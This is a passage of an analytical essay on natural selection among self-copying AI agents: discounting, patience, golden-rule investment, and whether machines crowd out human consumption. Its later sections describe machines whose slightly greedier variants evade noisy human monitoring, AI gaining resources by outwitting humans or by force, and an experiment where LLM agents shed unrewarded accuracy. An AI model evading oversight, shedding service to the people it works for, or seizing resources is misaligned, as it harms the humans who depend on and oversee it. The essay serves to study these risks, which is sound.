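The rule for who gives way has an even larger effect on how long agents should prepare before copying themselves. Take the agent from the earlier example, which trains for τ days and can then make 0.02τ copies a day for as long as it runs. Metz and colleagues compare six ways in which crowding might affect an organism with a similar life, and four of them have obvious counterparts in software. With a background deletion rate of 0.001 a day, their equations give these results:

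| Who loses out when the machines are full | Best training time |
|---|---|
| Any running copy, at random | 11.7 days |
| Newcomers, before they start | 1,000 days |
| Trained copies only | 1,000 days |
| Copies in training only | 3.3 hours |

When agents are evicted at random, the best training time is 11.7 days, the same as in a boom. An agent that tried to train for 1,000 days would almost certainly be evicted before it finished.

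If the operator refuses newcomers, a copy that has a machine can train safe from being replaced by one. Each extra day of training raises its later copying rate by a smaller percentage than the day before, but the gain stays above the deletion rate until day 1,000. The copy can then make 20 copying attempts a day, though almost all of them fail, as do its rivals'. Counting the risk of deletion during training, a new copy that plans to train for 1,000 days can expect to make about 32 times as many attempts as one that trains for 11.7 days.

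Selection favours the same long training if the operator evicts only trained copies, even though they then survive for just over three hours on average, because the danger begins only after the wait is over. If the operator evicts only copies in training, the best plan is to train for only three hours and then copy slowly for the next three years. Keeping established agents safe is therefore not enough to make selection favour patience, because agents have to survive the waiting period.

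In this last case, selection maximises neither r nor R₀. According to Metz and colleagues, the variant that can withstand the harshest crowding wins instead. As quicker trainees fill the machines, the operator has to evict trainees at a higher rate, which eliminates variants that train for longer. Metz and colleagues also warn that evolution maximises a single quantity only in rather special cases.

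### Newcomers that arrive fully grown

Among animals, the young often lose out when resources are scarce. A fledgling, for example, can't drive an adult bird from its territory. Baldini cites studies of large mammals in which hard times kill more juveniles than adults. De Vries and colleagues point out that species facing more danger tend to live faster, as one would expect if crowding mostly affected births and young animals.

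A new software copy has all its abilities from the start, and it may be better than the one it replaces. Shulman and Bostrom describe pressure on owners to switch to newer editions, and competition that could push wages down to the cost of running the latest minds. Less efficient editions could not then earn enough to cover their running costs. Shulman and Bostrom foresee very many short lives, even relative to the number of minds that exist at any one time.

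Discounting depends on an agent's life expectancy. If owners replaced agents at random after 30 days on average, turnover would be about 3.3 per cent a day. In a full population, that would also be the discount rate for opportunities an agent loses when it is replaced, even if its software could run for a million years.

Shulman and Bostrom expect this outcome only without subsidies. They raise the moral concern that dying young may be an especially serious loss for a mind that could have gone on for so long, which might give it a strong claim to resources that would extend its life. If societies met such claims by guaranteeing hardware to minds that are already running, they would also reduce turnover, and selection would favour more patient agents.

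Replacing an agent with a newer edition differs from evicting one at random, because the variant loses nothing if the new edition inherits the old one's attitude to the future. An operator might also delete the oldest copies first. With copying at 0.10 a day, each copy would then run for about ten days. Apart from accidents, an agent would lose nothing by waiting from its second day to its ninth to copy itself, but if it waited until the eleventh, it would be deleted first. A variant that needed only nine days to replace itself would spread, and as it did, the operator would have to delete copies sooner, until every copy got nine days. Agents that do not age would therefore have a fixed lifespan, which competition would keep shortening.

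Contracts or property rights could give running agents a secure place, so short lives are not certain. Without them, turnover at the compute limit is likely to be well above the accident rate, because new software agents need not be small and inexperienced, which is why newcomers usually lose in nature.

### When nothing gets replaced

If the operator protects running copies, only accidents free up machines, and better hardware makes accidents rarer. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being deleted per day, the discount rate is one in a million per day. If copies are never deleted, the discount rate is zero, and the agents value a later reward as much as an immediate one.

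With no deletions, however, no machine becomes vacant, so no new copy can start. An agent that would take one copy today over 100 next year does as well as one that would wait, because neither gets any. Selection therefore stops acting on when agents copy, although it would otherwise favour complete patience when there are no deletions.

Selection also slows when few copies get replaced. Suppose a new variant makes 10 per cent more copying attempts than the rest of the population. Under random eviction, with copying at 0.10 a day, it takes about two and a half years to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. If the operator refuses newcomers and accidents occur at 0.001 a day, it takes about 260 years. With hardware ten times as reliable, it takes 2,600 years. A full population with secure places could therefore stay as impatient as it was during its growth for centuries.

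Variants that live longer and reproduce more slowly can become common even without an advantage. *The biased evolution of generation time* (Verin, Bourg and colleagues, 2015) models a population in which crowding kills eggs or newborns, and adults that are more likely to survive to the next season lay fewer eggs at a time. Every variant has the same number of surviving offspring over its lifetime, so selection favours none of them. But mutations arise only in newborns, and a population of long-lived adults has few newborns, so once a long-lived variant takes over it tends to stay. In the model, adults' chance of surviving to the next season could evolve anywhere between 0 and 99 per cent. It was above 50 per cent about 86 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent was the most common value.

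Verin and colleagues call this turnover bias. It would probably be weaker in software, where exact copying produces few mutations and most new variants may come from developers, who can release a new model even if the old one rarely copies itself. A long-lived agent is also not necessarily patient, since it could still choose one copy now over several later.

All of this assumes the number of machines is fixed. An agent that can pay for new hardware does not have to wait for another agent to lose its place.

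## What if copies must be bought with savings?

Copying software costs almost nothing, but every copy needs a machine to run on. If machines are for sale, the number of copies in a lineage depends on what the lineage can afford, and a lineage that invests now can afford more later. Hanson built his 1994 essay on a difference between human parents and uploads, his word at the time for human minds run as software. Uploads with twice the money can order twice as many copies, as long as factories can make enough machines, but parents can't use twice the money to raise children twice as fast.

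### Who pays for a copy

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with all her skills but without her job, her spouse or her possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. Even a copy that began in debt might have such a life, so a lender can pay for the machine and collect repayments from the copy's wages. Each new lawyer lowers the wage, and copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest that any capable upload will accept. By then a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

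In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes such a world in detail and calls its inhabitants ems. Copying is so easy that wages stay at subsistence level, yet the economy might double every month. An em whose pay barely covers its running costs and loan payments can't save anything, and the return on its machine goes to the lender. Such an em's patience has little effect on anyone's wealth. Selection for patience acts on the owners of capital, who may be richer ems, clans of copies, or retired humans living off their investments.

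Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour the lineages with the highest long-run return on everything they pay for, including copies, training and leisure. Lineages that are reluctant to copy lose because they pass up investments that would have paid off. If a lineage makes too many copies because it likes having them, its numbers grow at first but fall later.

A made-up example shows how long a careful lineage might take to overtake a reckless one. Each starts with 100 units of wealth, and a copy with its machine costs one unit. The reckless lineage buys 100 copies, which compete with each other for the same jobs and earn it 2 per cent a month. The careful one buys 50 copies, puts the rest into factories, and earns 6 per cent a month overall. If each lineage keeps its mix as it grows, the careful one has more copies after about a year and a half, and more than five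 times as many after five years.

Competition also eliminates what Hanson calls frills, meaning consumption that doesn't add its share to long-run productivity. Raising children is probably a frill, since a copied adult offers a fresh perspective more cheaply. But competition doesn't make uploads as poor as possible. If a holiday raises a worker's later output by more than it costs, lineages that allow it will outgrow lineages that don't.

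### What patience earns

An impatient lineage spends more on frills, which here means anything except running costs, repairs and profitable holidays. A lineage that buys no frills increases its wealth at a rate A, and any spending on frills lowers that rate.

How much it spends depends on its pure time preference, p, and on how much less an extra unit is worth to it when it is already spending a lot. The usual simple assumption is logarithmic utility, under which a 1 per cent increase in spending adds the same amount of utility whether the spender is rich or poor. An extra unit is therefore worth 1/C to a lineage that is already spending C. If the lineage saves that unit for a time t, it grows into e^(At) units, and the lineage marks down their value by the factor e^(−pt). It has no reason to shift spending in either direction when

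1/C(0) = e^((A − p)t) / C(t)

which means that its spending grows at the rate A − p. For its wealth to keep pace, the lineage must spend exactly the fraction p of its wealth in each period, and then its wealth also grows at A − p.

Suppose A is 0.10 a month and two lineages start out equally rich, one with a p of 0.05 a month and the other with a p of 0.01. After 100 months the first has multiplied its wealth by about 150 and the second by about 8,100. The second, more patient lineage is then e⁴, or about 55, times as rich as the first and owns 98 per cent of their combined wealth. This ratio depends only on the difference in p, which is 0.04 a month over 100 months, because both lineages earn the same return A.

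Selection slows as the remaining lineages become more alike. A lineage with a p of zero takes 4,000 months, or more than 300 years, to gain a 55-fold lead over one with a p of 0.001 a month.

A patient lineage still gains wealth relative to an impatient one when no more machines can be built, provided that owners can sell the machines they have. Suppose each machine earns one unit a month, and the same two lineages begin with equal wealth, all of it in machines. On average they want to spend 3 per cent of their wealth a month. Since they can't build more machines, their total spending has to equal what the machines earn, so a machine must cost about 33 units. The impatient lineage spends more than its machines earn, and sells some of them to the patient one to cover the difference. After 100 months the patient lineage is again 55 times as rich as the impatient one, and the price of a machine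 has risen close to 100 units.

So if owners can trade machines, selection on patience continues as fast in a full population as in a boom, even when running copies are safe from eviction. All of this assumes secure property, since a lineage gains nothing by saving what others can steal.

### Interest and growth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses a more general version of the same calculation:

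r = p + a·g

Here r is the market rate of return, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and a measures aversion to uneven consumption. When a is 1, utility is logarithmic. When a is 2, a person whose consumption rises by 1 per cent values an extra unit about 2 per cent less. Economists call this equation the Ramsey rule, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) describe it as central to every model of how economies change over time. They include the chance of death in p, but a lineage that keeps the savings of its deleted copies has much less reason to include it.

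For humans, Hanson sets a at about 1 and p at about 3 per cent a year, a rate that halves the value of a benefit in 23 years. This halving has the same source as Rogers's kinship term. In 1995 consumption per head was growing by 2 per cent a year, so the rule gives a return of 5 per cent. Population was growing by 1.4 per cent, so total consumption was growing by 3.4 per cent, which was less than the return investors were earning.

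Exact copying removes Hanson's reason for expecting a pure time preference, p, of 3 per cent. If we treat a lineage as a single investor with an a of 1, and g is the growth rate of its total spending, the rule becomes r = p + g. The interest rate therefore exceeds the lineage's growth rate by p. In an economy of such lineages, the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate is the average p, weighted by wealth.

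Selection narrows this gap. In the example with an A of 0.10, the two lineages' combined wealth at first grows by 7 per cent a month, 3 points below the interest rate. As the patient lineage takes over, growth rises towards 9 per cent and the gap shrinks towards 1 point. If still more patient variants keep appearing, the average p approaches zero and the growth rate approaches the interest rate.

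When the two are equal, consumption is at the highest level that can be sustained. This condition is called the golden rule. Suppose a population of copies grows by 5 per cent a month, and a copy with k units of equipment produces 2√k units a month. Giving new copies the same equipment takes 0.05k units a month for each existing copy.

| Equipment per copy | Monthly output per copy | Needed to equip newcomers | Left to consume | Return on one more unit of equipment |
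|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10% |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| 900 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 3.3% |

Consumption is highest with 400 units of equipment, where the return on equipment equals the growth rate of the population.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found that selection leads to saving at the golden-rule rate. In their model, a family line grows faster the more its members consume, so the types that save at this rate can support the most descendants. In equilibrium, only the fittest preferences remain, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. Consumption here means the food and shelter people need to raise children. The nearest equivalent for software is the cost of running copies. A lineage that saved more than the golden-rule rate would have fewer resources for running its copies, though some kinds of competition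 might push it to save that much anyway.

People do not behave quite like this. According to Collins, Hansson and Stuart used population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins adds that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden-rule level, while some Asian countries come closer to it.

### One lineage, two discount rates

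Hansson and Stuart's agents can discount at the rate of population growth and still count every generation equally, because they act as if adding up the welfare of each generation's average member. For example, if each generation is ten times as large as the one before, an agent that gives each member of the next generation a tenth of the weight of a person alive now gives both generations the same total weight.

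The same arithmetic reconciles the two predictions about software. In an em economy that doubles every month, a lineage that cares only about its distant share of the population discounts copies at a continuous rate of 69 per cent a month (the natural logarithm of two). Its discount rate for shares of the population is zero, because it values 0.1 per cent of the population next month as much as 0.1 per cent now.

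The Ramsey rule can describe the same choices and the same interest rate of 69 per cent a month either for individual copies or for the whole lineage. A single em at subsistence consumes the same amount every month, so for individual copies the growth rate g is zero and the discount rate p has to account for all of the interest rate. The lineage's total spending grows by 69 per cent a month, so for the lineage g accounts for all of the interest rate and p is zero.

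The two descriptions agree completely only once selection has left patient lineages owning nearly everything. Until then, the interest rate is above the growth rate, and a lineage with a p of zero discounts copies at the interest rate. When the economy in the earlier example is growing by 7 per cent a month, such a lineage can still earn 10 per cent on its own investments. It will therefore choose 100 copies now over 108 next month, even though the 108 would be a larger share of the population.

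Success in numbers and success in wealth also differ if some lineages do the work while others own the machines. Hanson warned that people who didn't want to be copied often might leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Such a lineage could have high wealth per member but few members. An em lineage that supplied most of the workers and owned none of the machines would have the opposite problem. Growth-rate discounting describes success in numbers, and patience describes success in wealth, so it matters which of these the lineage passes on.

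### A month that lasts 83 years

Ems might run at up to a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an em would experience 83 years in a calendar month, so a discount rate of 69 per cent a month, which seems very impatient, would be about 0.8 per cent per subjective year. Most economists would call that rate very patient in a human.

| What the lineage compares | What it treats as equal | Discount rate |
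|---|---|---|
| Copies, by the calendar | 1 now and 2 next month | 69% a month |
| Copies, by the clock of an em at 1,000 times human speed | 1 now and 1.008 a subjective year later | 0.8% a subjective year |
| Shares of the whole economy | 0.1% now and 0.1% next month | 0 |

Hanson pointed out that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast upload, so an upload with ordinary human values would find saving less attractive. Suppose a fast upload keeps the human p of 3 per cent a year by its own clock, which is 250 per cent a month by the calendar. Even with a return of 69 per cent a month, it would spend so quickly that its wealth halved every 12 days. Each month, a human with the same p and the same return would spend only 0.25 per cent of their wealth and almost double the rest.

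Hanson therefore expected slower individuals to be much more tempted to save if fast uploads drove up interest rates. Under selection, fast ems may lose nearly all their time preference. An em running at a thousand times human speed would need a p of about 0.012 per cent per subjective year to match the patient lineage in the earlier example. Alternatively, fast ems may keep their human attitudes and end up working for slow owners. *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, suggests a similar but deliberate arrangement in which slower ems are put in charge of long-term decisions.

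### When the more patient investor loses

So far the lineages have differed only in p. If they also differ in their aversion to uneven consumption, the more patient one can fall behind. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives the growth of an investor's consumption as

(r − p)/a

Suppose the return is 0.10 a year. An investor with p = 0.03 and a = 1 grows by 7 per cent a year. An investor with p = 0.01 and a = 2 is more patient by the usual definition but grows by only 4.5 per cent. If both start with the same consumption, the less patient investor consumes 12 times as much as the more patient one after a century.

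The second investor expects to be much richer later and wants steadier spending over time, so it spends more now. It spends 5.5 per cent of its wealth a year, while the first spends 3 per cent. An investor with an a of 2 could grow at the full 10 per cent only if p were −0.10, so it would have to prefer later consumption to the same consumption now. Looking only at p would therefore lead an observer to misjudge which lineages selection favours.

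The outcome also depends on the return on savings. At a return of 5 per cent a year, both investors' wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. At lower returns, the more patient investor's wealth grows faster, because there is less future wealth to spread evenly over time.

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) combines these effects in a survival index, which depends on an investor's patience, relative risk aversion and accuracy of beliefs. Only an investor with the lowest index survives in the long run. Without uncertainty, the index is p + a·g, the interest rate an investor needs to keep up with an economy growing at g. If the economy grows by 7 per cent a year, the less patient of the two investors needs 10 per cent and the more patient one needs 15. If the economy isn't growing, each needs only its own p, so the more patient investor survives. Differences in aversion to uneven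 consumption could therefore protect some impatient lineages during a boom, but not after growth stops.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive in economies where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. This result agrees with the simple index when growth is zero. Of two equally patient traders, the one with more accurate beliefs wins. Among traders who learn by Bayes's rule and don't rule out the truth from the start, those with fewer unknowns to estimate have the advantage.

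Mistaken beliefs can slow the growth of wealth as much as impatience does. Suppose traders can bet every month, at even odds, on an event with a 50 per cent chance. A trader with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance is 60 per cent will bet a fifth of its wealth on the event each time. After one win and one loss, 100 units become 96, a loss of about 2 per cent a month. Adding 0.02 to p would have the same effect. A patient lineage with poor forecasts can therefore lose to a less patient one with better forecasts.

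These results depend on markets where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley found that without such markets, other features of traders' preferences can affect survival, and the market may no longer select the most accurate traders. Ems might well face this problem. A copy that can't insure itself against losing its job, or can't borrow against future wages, may invest less well than its patience and knowledge would otherwise allow.

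### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

Selection for patience may already have happened in humans. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2024) starts from the long fall in real interest rates, from around 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today. The return on English land fell from about 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 per cent.

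With a fixed p, the Ramsey rule predicts that interest rates rose over recent centuries, when in fact they fell. Using his standard values, Hanson inferred that returns rose from 3 per cent in 1750 to 5 per cent in 1995, because consumption per head had started to grow. Hansson and Stuart's model has a similar problem. Collins observes that if evolution keeps up with population growth, discount rates should have risen in recent centuries. Longer lives might have made people more willing to save, but life expectancy in England did not rise until the nineteenth century, long after interest rates had begun to fall.

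In Stefanski and Trew's model, parents choose between consuming, saving and having children. Children are partly an investment, so patient parents have more of them, and the children inherit their parents' patience exactly. Each generation, a family line's share of the population is multiplied by an amount proportional to its discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains when the benefit arrives one generation later. A line with a discount factor of 0.2 therefore doubles every generation relative to a line with a discount factor of 0.1.

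The model has 10,000 family lines and 28 periods of 25 years, from 1300 to 2000. Stefanski and Trew take the present spread of patience from experiments in Denmark and a worldwide survey of preferences, then calculate backwards to find the spread in 1300. Their parameters imply that the average discount factor corresponded to a discount rate of about 13 per cent a year in 1300 and about 6 per cent in 2000. Stefanski and Trew set an upper limit on patience, so even the most patient line discounts at about 2 per cent a year, and the model can't show whether selection would reduce the discount rate to zero.

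Interest rates fall by nine percentage points in this model and by less than two in a version where everyone is equally patient. Stefanski and Trew treat the difference between such pairs of models as the effect of selection. Adding economic growth and changing life expectancy doesn't change this effect much. Selection explains roughly all of the fall if one compares only the first and last interest rates in the series. On measures that use more of the data, it explains 59 to 69 per cent of the average trend and 53 to 69 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Those measures leave about a third or more of the fall to other causes.

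The share of British output going into investment also rose over the same seven centuries, and the version of the model with economic growth matches that rise fairly well up to about 1800. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers left more surviving children, and the model roughly reproduces this pattern for all but the largest estates. But a father could be rich without being patient, so the wills are only indirect evidence that patient fathers left more children.

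The main weakness is that nobody measured patience in 1300. Selection in the model is so strong that a line with a discount factor of 0.5 would outgrow a line with 0.05 by a factor of 10²⁸ in 28 generations. The discount factors that were most common in 1300 could therefore be missing from any modern survey, and Stefanski and Trew have to assume a smooth mathematical shape for the distribution to fill them in. They also tune the model to the return on shares rather than the interest rates they want to explain, and compare only how far rates fell.

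Direct evidence that patient people have more children is thin. Stefanski and Trew cite a study of families in Bangladesh, find the same pattern in a German household survey, and compare average patience with birth rates across countries after adjusting for the cost of raising children. Children also do not inherit their parents' patience exactly. If the errors go equally in both directions, they speed up selection, because the few children who are more patient than their parents start the fastest-growing family lines. Errors that pulled children's patience strongly towards the average could slow selection down, but Stefanski and Trew had no data to estimate them. AI agents that copy themselves exactly would fit the assumption of perfect inheritance far better than people do.

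Even if the model is right, seven centuries have not been long enough for selection to produce the result it predicts. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* (2018), Hanson notes that financial returns have long been well above growth rates, and asks why no nation, religion or firm has saved enough to buy influence over the future cheaply. He considers three explanations. Genes may still control how cultures treat the future, in which case the kinship discount still applies. Cultures may have learned to distrust long-term plans and large funds, because people manage them badly or steal from them. Hanson leans towards the third explanation, that cultures have not found reliable ways to plan that far ahead.

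A reader of the post objected that ageing explains most discounting, whether or not a species reproduces sexually, because people have little use for wealth they receive in old age. Ems that copied themselves exactly and didn't age would have neither the kinship discount nor the ageing discount. But they would still have human minds, and might be no better than humans at planning for centuries or at choosing trustworthy managers for their savings.

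## Can selection push investment past the useful point?

In Hansson and Stuart's model, selection stops favoring higher saving at the golden rule because a family line that saved more would raise fewer children. But machines that work for humans could make more machines by making fewer consumption goods, since their owners' food and holidays don't help the machines multiply.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether markets would stop selection from pushing investment past the useful point. Prices can keep the economy efficient if buyers know exactly which software each machine runs. But if buyers are even slightly unsure, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and humans consume nothing.

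### Machines that make machines

The model economy runs on hardware and electricity. Hardware lasts one period, and the electricity supply is fixed at one unit per period. Output can become either consumption goods or new hardware. Humans own the electricity and the firms, and each firm runs one machine.

The software on a machine determines how the machine's output is split. A machine of type h first makes h new machines and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. Every new machine gets a copy of the same software. The firm chooses only how much electricity to buy, so it can unplug a machine but can't reprogram it.

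Suppose H machines share the electricity and together produce 4H/(H+1) units of output. This formula breaks one of the paper's technical conditions, that the first tiny amount of each input must be infinitely productive, but the example works without it. It may help to count H in millions, so that one more machine changes output only slightly.

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for humans | Extra output per machine added |
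|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Humans consume most when H is 1. An additional machine then adds just enough output to replace itself, which is the golden rule for an economy that isn't growing. When H is 3, an additional machine takes one unit of output to build and adds only 0.25.

The number of machines can still rise to 3, because until then the average machine produces more than enough to replace itself. Near that point, a new machine produces about one unit, but it takes electricity from the others, whose output falls by 0.75. Similarly, in overfishing, a new boat may catch enough to cover its costs even if other boats would have caught most of those fish.

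### Why small mutations escape the market

In the efficient economy, H is 1 and a unit of electricity trades for one unit of consumption goods. If a copying error produces a machine with an h of 1.5, that machine uses the usual amount of electricity to make 1.5 machines and only 0.5 units of consumption goods.

If buyers can identify the mutant's offspring, they may pay nothing for them. The firm would then earn 0.5 and pay 1 for electricity, so it would unplug the mutant. The efficient outcome is stable at such prices. But if the mutant's offspring sold for the normal price of 1, the firm would earn 2 in total, the same as from a normal machine, and would have no reason to unplug the mutant.

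If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same amount of electricity, and any type with an h above 1 spreads. Making all machines cheaper doesn't stop this, because each firm normally buys one machine and sells one, so the price cancels out.

The main result of Ely and Szentes concerns the cases in between. Before buying a machine, buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines its maker produced. A normal machine makes one, so if the error is never more than 0.1, a reading above 1.1 proves the maker was a mutant. Buyers assume the maker was normal if the reading is between 0.9 and 1.1, because nearly all machines are normal.

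Suppose the probability of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. Suppose also that buyers destroy all the offspring of any mutant they detect.

| Copies the mutant makes | Chance of detection | Average number of surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

The mutant that makes only 1 per cent more copies spreads, but those that make more than that die out. Halving the number of extra copies cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough mutation always gains more than it loses.

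In general, if errors never exceed a, a mutant has on average

h · G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1, this number rises with h at the rate G(a) − g(a), where g is the probability density of the error. G(a) is 1, because no error is larger than a, and g(a) is 0, because errors become vanishingly rare near the limit. The rate is therefore positive however small a is.

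Better monitoring slows the mutants down. With errors of up to 0.1, the most successful mutant in the example gains on normal machines by about 0.5 per cent per generation and takes 140 generations to double in number relative to them, compared with about 14,000 generations with errors of up to 0.01. Ely and Szentes test whether a rare mutant can spread, but do not follow what happens afterwards. Once mutants were common, a reading of 1.09 would be a bad sign, and buyers might pay less for machines with high readings.

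The proof also requires errors to tail off gradually. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect 5 per cent of the mutants that make 1.01 copies, and this type would die out. Most measurement errors tail off, but "any imperfection" slightly overstates the theorem.

The outcome with three machines is stable because each has only enough electricity to make one copy. A machine that tried to make more would fail, and one that made fewer would die out. Electricity becomes worthless to its owners because it no longer produces anything they can consume. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets lead to efficient outcomes.

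### Investment without patience

Someone who saw only how much this economy invests would think its investors were extremely patient. A human who willingly gave up one unit of consumption now for 0.25 units next period would have to value a unit next period four times as much as a unit now. Even an investor with zero pure time preference would stop at one machine.

But the machines need not have any time preference. Each follows an instruction about what to make first, and makes all its copies in the same period. The variants differ in how much they leave for humans, and none chooses between making a copy now and making one later. A high rate of investment is therefore poor evidence that selection has produced patience.

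In Hansson and Stuart's model, families use capital to feed themselves, but in the machine economy the capital is the population. Selection therefore eliminates human consumption as waste, or what Hanson would call a frill.

### Who gets the fixed resource

The economist Anton Korinek had already put humans and machines on the same footing. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply:

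L′ = G(x) · L

Here L is the amount of labour that humans or machines supply now, L′ is the amount next period, and x is what each unit absorbs, including food for humans and electricity for machines. The growth function G shows how fast the humans or machines multiply and is unrelated to the error probabilities above. Korinek notes that one can describe their behaviour equally well as maximising utility or as maximising growth.

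Machines can help humans in this framework even when both need the same scarce land or energy. If land and energy earn half of all income, machines increase the number of humans the economy can support when they do more than twice as much work as humans for the same upkeep. Less productive machines reduce that number.

If machines are productive enough, at one extreme humans could collect all the income from land and energy while machines get only their upkeep. At the other extreme, machines could collect that income and produce solely for each other. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need humans to create demand, since machines also create demand when they buy parts and power.

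If human labour is worthless, the earlier example shows both extremes. With one machine, output is 2. One unit replaces the machine, and the other goes to humans, who own the electricity. With three machines, all output goes to upkeep. In Korinek's framework, the outcome depends on who controls the fixed resource, but Ely and Szentes reach the second extreme even though humans still own all the electricity.

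Machines could also gain control of resources legally. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that they might accumulate wealth by being more productive or more patient, or take it by outwitting humans or by force. Greater patience would work as it did for the lineage that gradually bought up its rival's machines. But that lineage would only run three machines where one gives the largest surplus if it wanted as many copies as possible rather than wealth.

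In Korinek's model, if machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and numbers eventually fall towards zero unless machines get no property rights, have no use for the resources that go into human goods, or need something that only human labour can provide.

Korinek sees early signs of this process in large technology companies. The Darden School of Business article *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* gives the example of server farms, on which such companies spent 20 billion dollars in 2018. But companies also invest heavily when they expect to pay their shareholders more later. Showing that investment had passed the golden rule would require evidence that it was lowering what humans could consume in the long run.

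### Owners, copies and energy

In Ely and Szentes's model, firms seek profit and let software decide how to split output. Leaving such decisions to software is becoming more realistic. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) describes a rapid shift from AI that advises humans to AI that decides how to reach the goals humans set.

The assumption that humans have so few ways to respond is more doubtful. A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, responded to an earlier draft by suggesting letting costs rise as machines multiply, allowing richer contracts between humans and machines, and letting mutants compete with other machines.

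Rising costs and competition between machines don't change the result in the 2024 version. Output per machine already falls from 2 to 1 as the number of machines rises from 1 to 3, and the mutants already compete with other machines for electricity. These limits stop the machines from multiplying only once nothing is left for humans. Better contracts are more promising, but they work only if the machines respond to rewards. The machines in the model follow fixed instructions, so humans would have to ensure that the variants that serve them are copied more.

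The model also assumes that each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes. If owners instead installed every copy from a master file, they could check that it was identical without understanding how it worked, and could remove all copying errors. Checking is harder when AI systems train their successors, because each successor's software is new and owners have to judge it by its performance. Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue in *The Selfish Machine* that developers' control over copying may also let them select for obedience.

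Human consumption would still disappear if the energy supply kept growing. If electricity grew by 10 per cent each period, the economy would settle at about 2.6 machines per unit of electricity instead of 3, and all output would still go into machines. With unlimited energy, human consumption could keep growing. Suppose every machine could always produce two units. Machines that made 1.5 copies and 0.5 units of consumption goods would become a shrinking share of the total, but their number, and the consumption they provided, would still grow by half each period.

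The outcome with zero consumption also requires the owners of electricity to keep supplying it for free. Firms whose machines make no consumption goods couldn't pay even a small minimum price in those goods, so the machines would stop if the owners insisted on one. Humans would still need a working machine of the original type to start again.

### Paying for what humans consume

In one experiment, selection removed a service that nobody paid for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents that used the same language model but had different standing instructions. In one market, agents earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a small chunk of text) they wrote. At first they used about 309 tokens per problem, enough to exhaust their starting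 balance of 1,000 in five rounds. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt.

After 25 rounds, the agents used about 160 tokens per problem, and their accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 per cent. Wrong answers earned no extra reward, but working out the right ones took tokens. In a second market, which charged nothing for tokens and fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The agents didn't know the rules of either market and got no feedback, so they couldn't have planned these changes. The experiment supports the idea that selection removes service that uses resources but brings no reward. It doesn't test whether slight errors in monitoring are enough for this to happen, because accuracy was either not checked at all or checked perfectly.

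Imperfect monitoring can be good enough in the model of Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An AI system can spend a fraction c of its resources on serving humans or put everything into copying itself. Humans reward a system that serves them with probability s and one that doesn't with probability 1 − s. The reward is a fraction B of the system's normal yield, and selection favours full service if

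(2s − 1) · B ≥ c

For example, suppose serving humans takes 10 per cent of an AI system's resources, and humans reward 75 per cent of the systems that serve them and 25 per cent of those that don't. To make up for the resources used, the reward must be worth at least 20 per cent of the normal yield. If humans can't tell the two kinds of system apart, no reward is large enough. Making humans richer or more numerous isn't enough either if AI lineages that did nothing to help benefit equally.

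The two models give different results under imperfect monitoring because humans respond differently in them. When a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model serves a little less often, its expected rewards fall in proportion. In Ely and Szentes's model, a slightly greedier machine loses almost nothing, because buyers ignore readings that a normal machine could have produced. A regulator with the same noisy readings could select against greedier machines by scrapping an extra 2 per cent of a machine's offspring for each 1 per cent by which its reading rose. Mutants that made 1 per cent more copies would then lose more than they gained. Buyers have no incentive to do this while nearly all machines are normal.

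Simply limiting the number of machines would not work. Suppose a regulator in the earlier example capped the number at one by scrapping any surplus at random. Machines that put all their output into making two copies would still double in number relative to machines that made one copy and one unit of consumption goods. The type that only made copies would take over, and consumption would again fall to zero.

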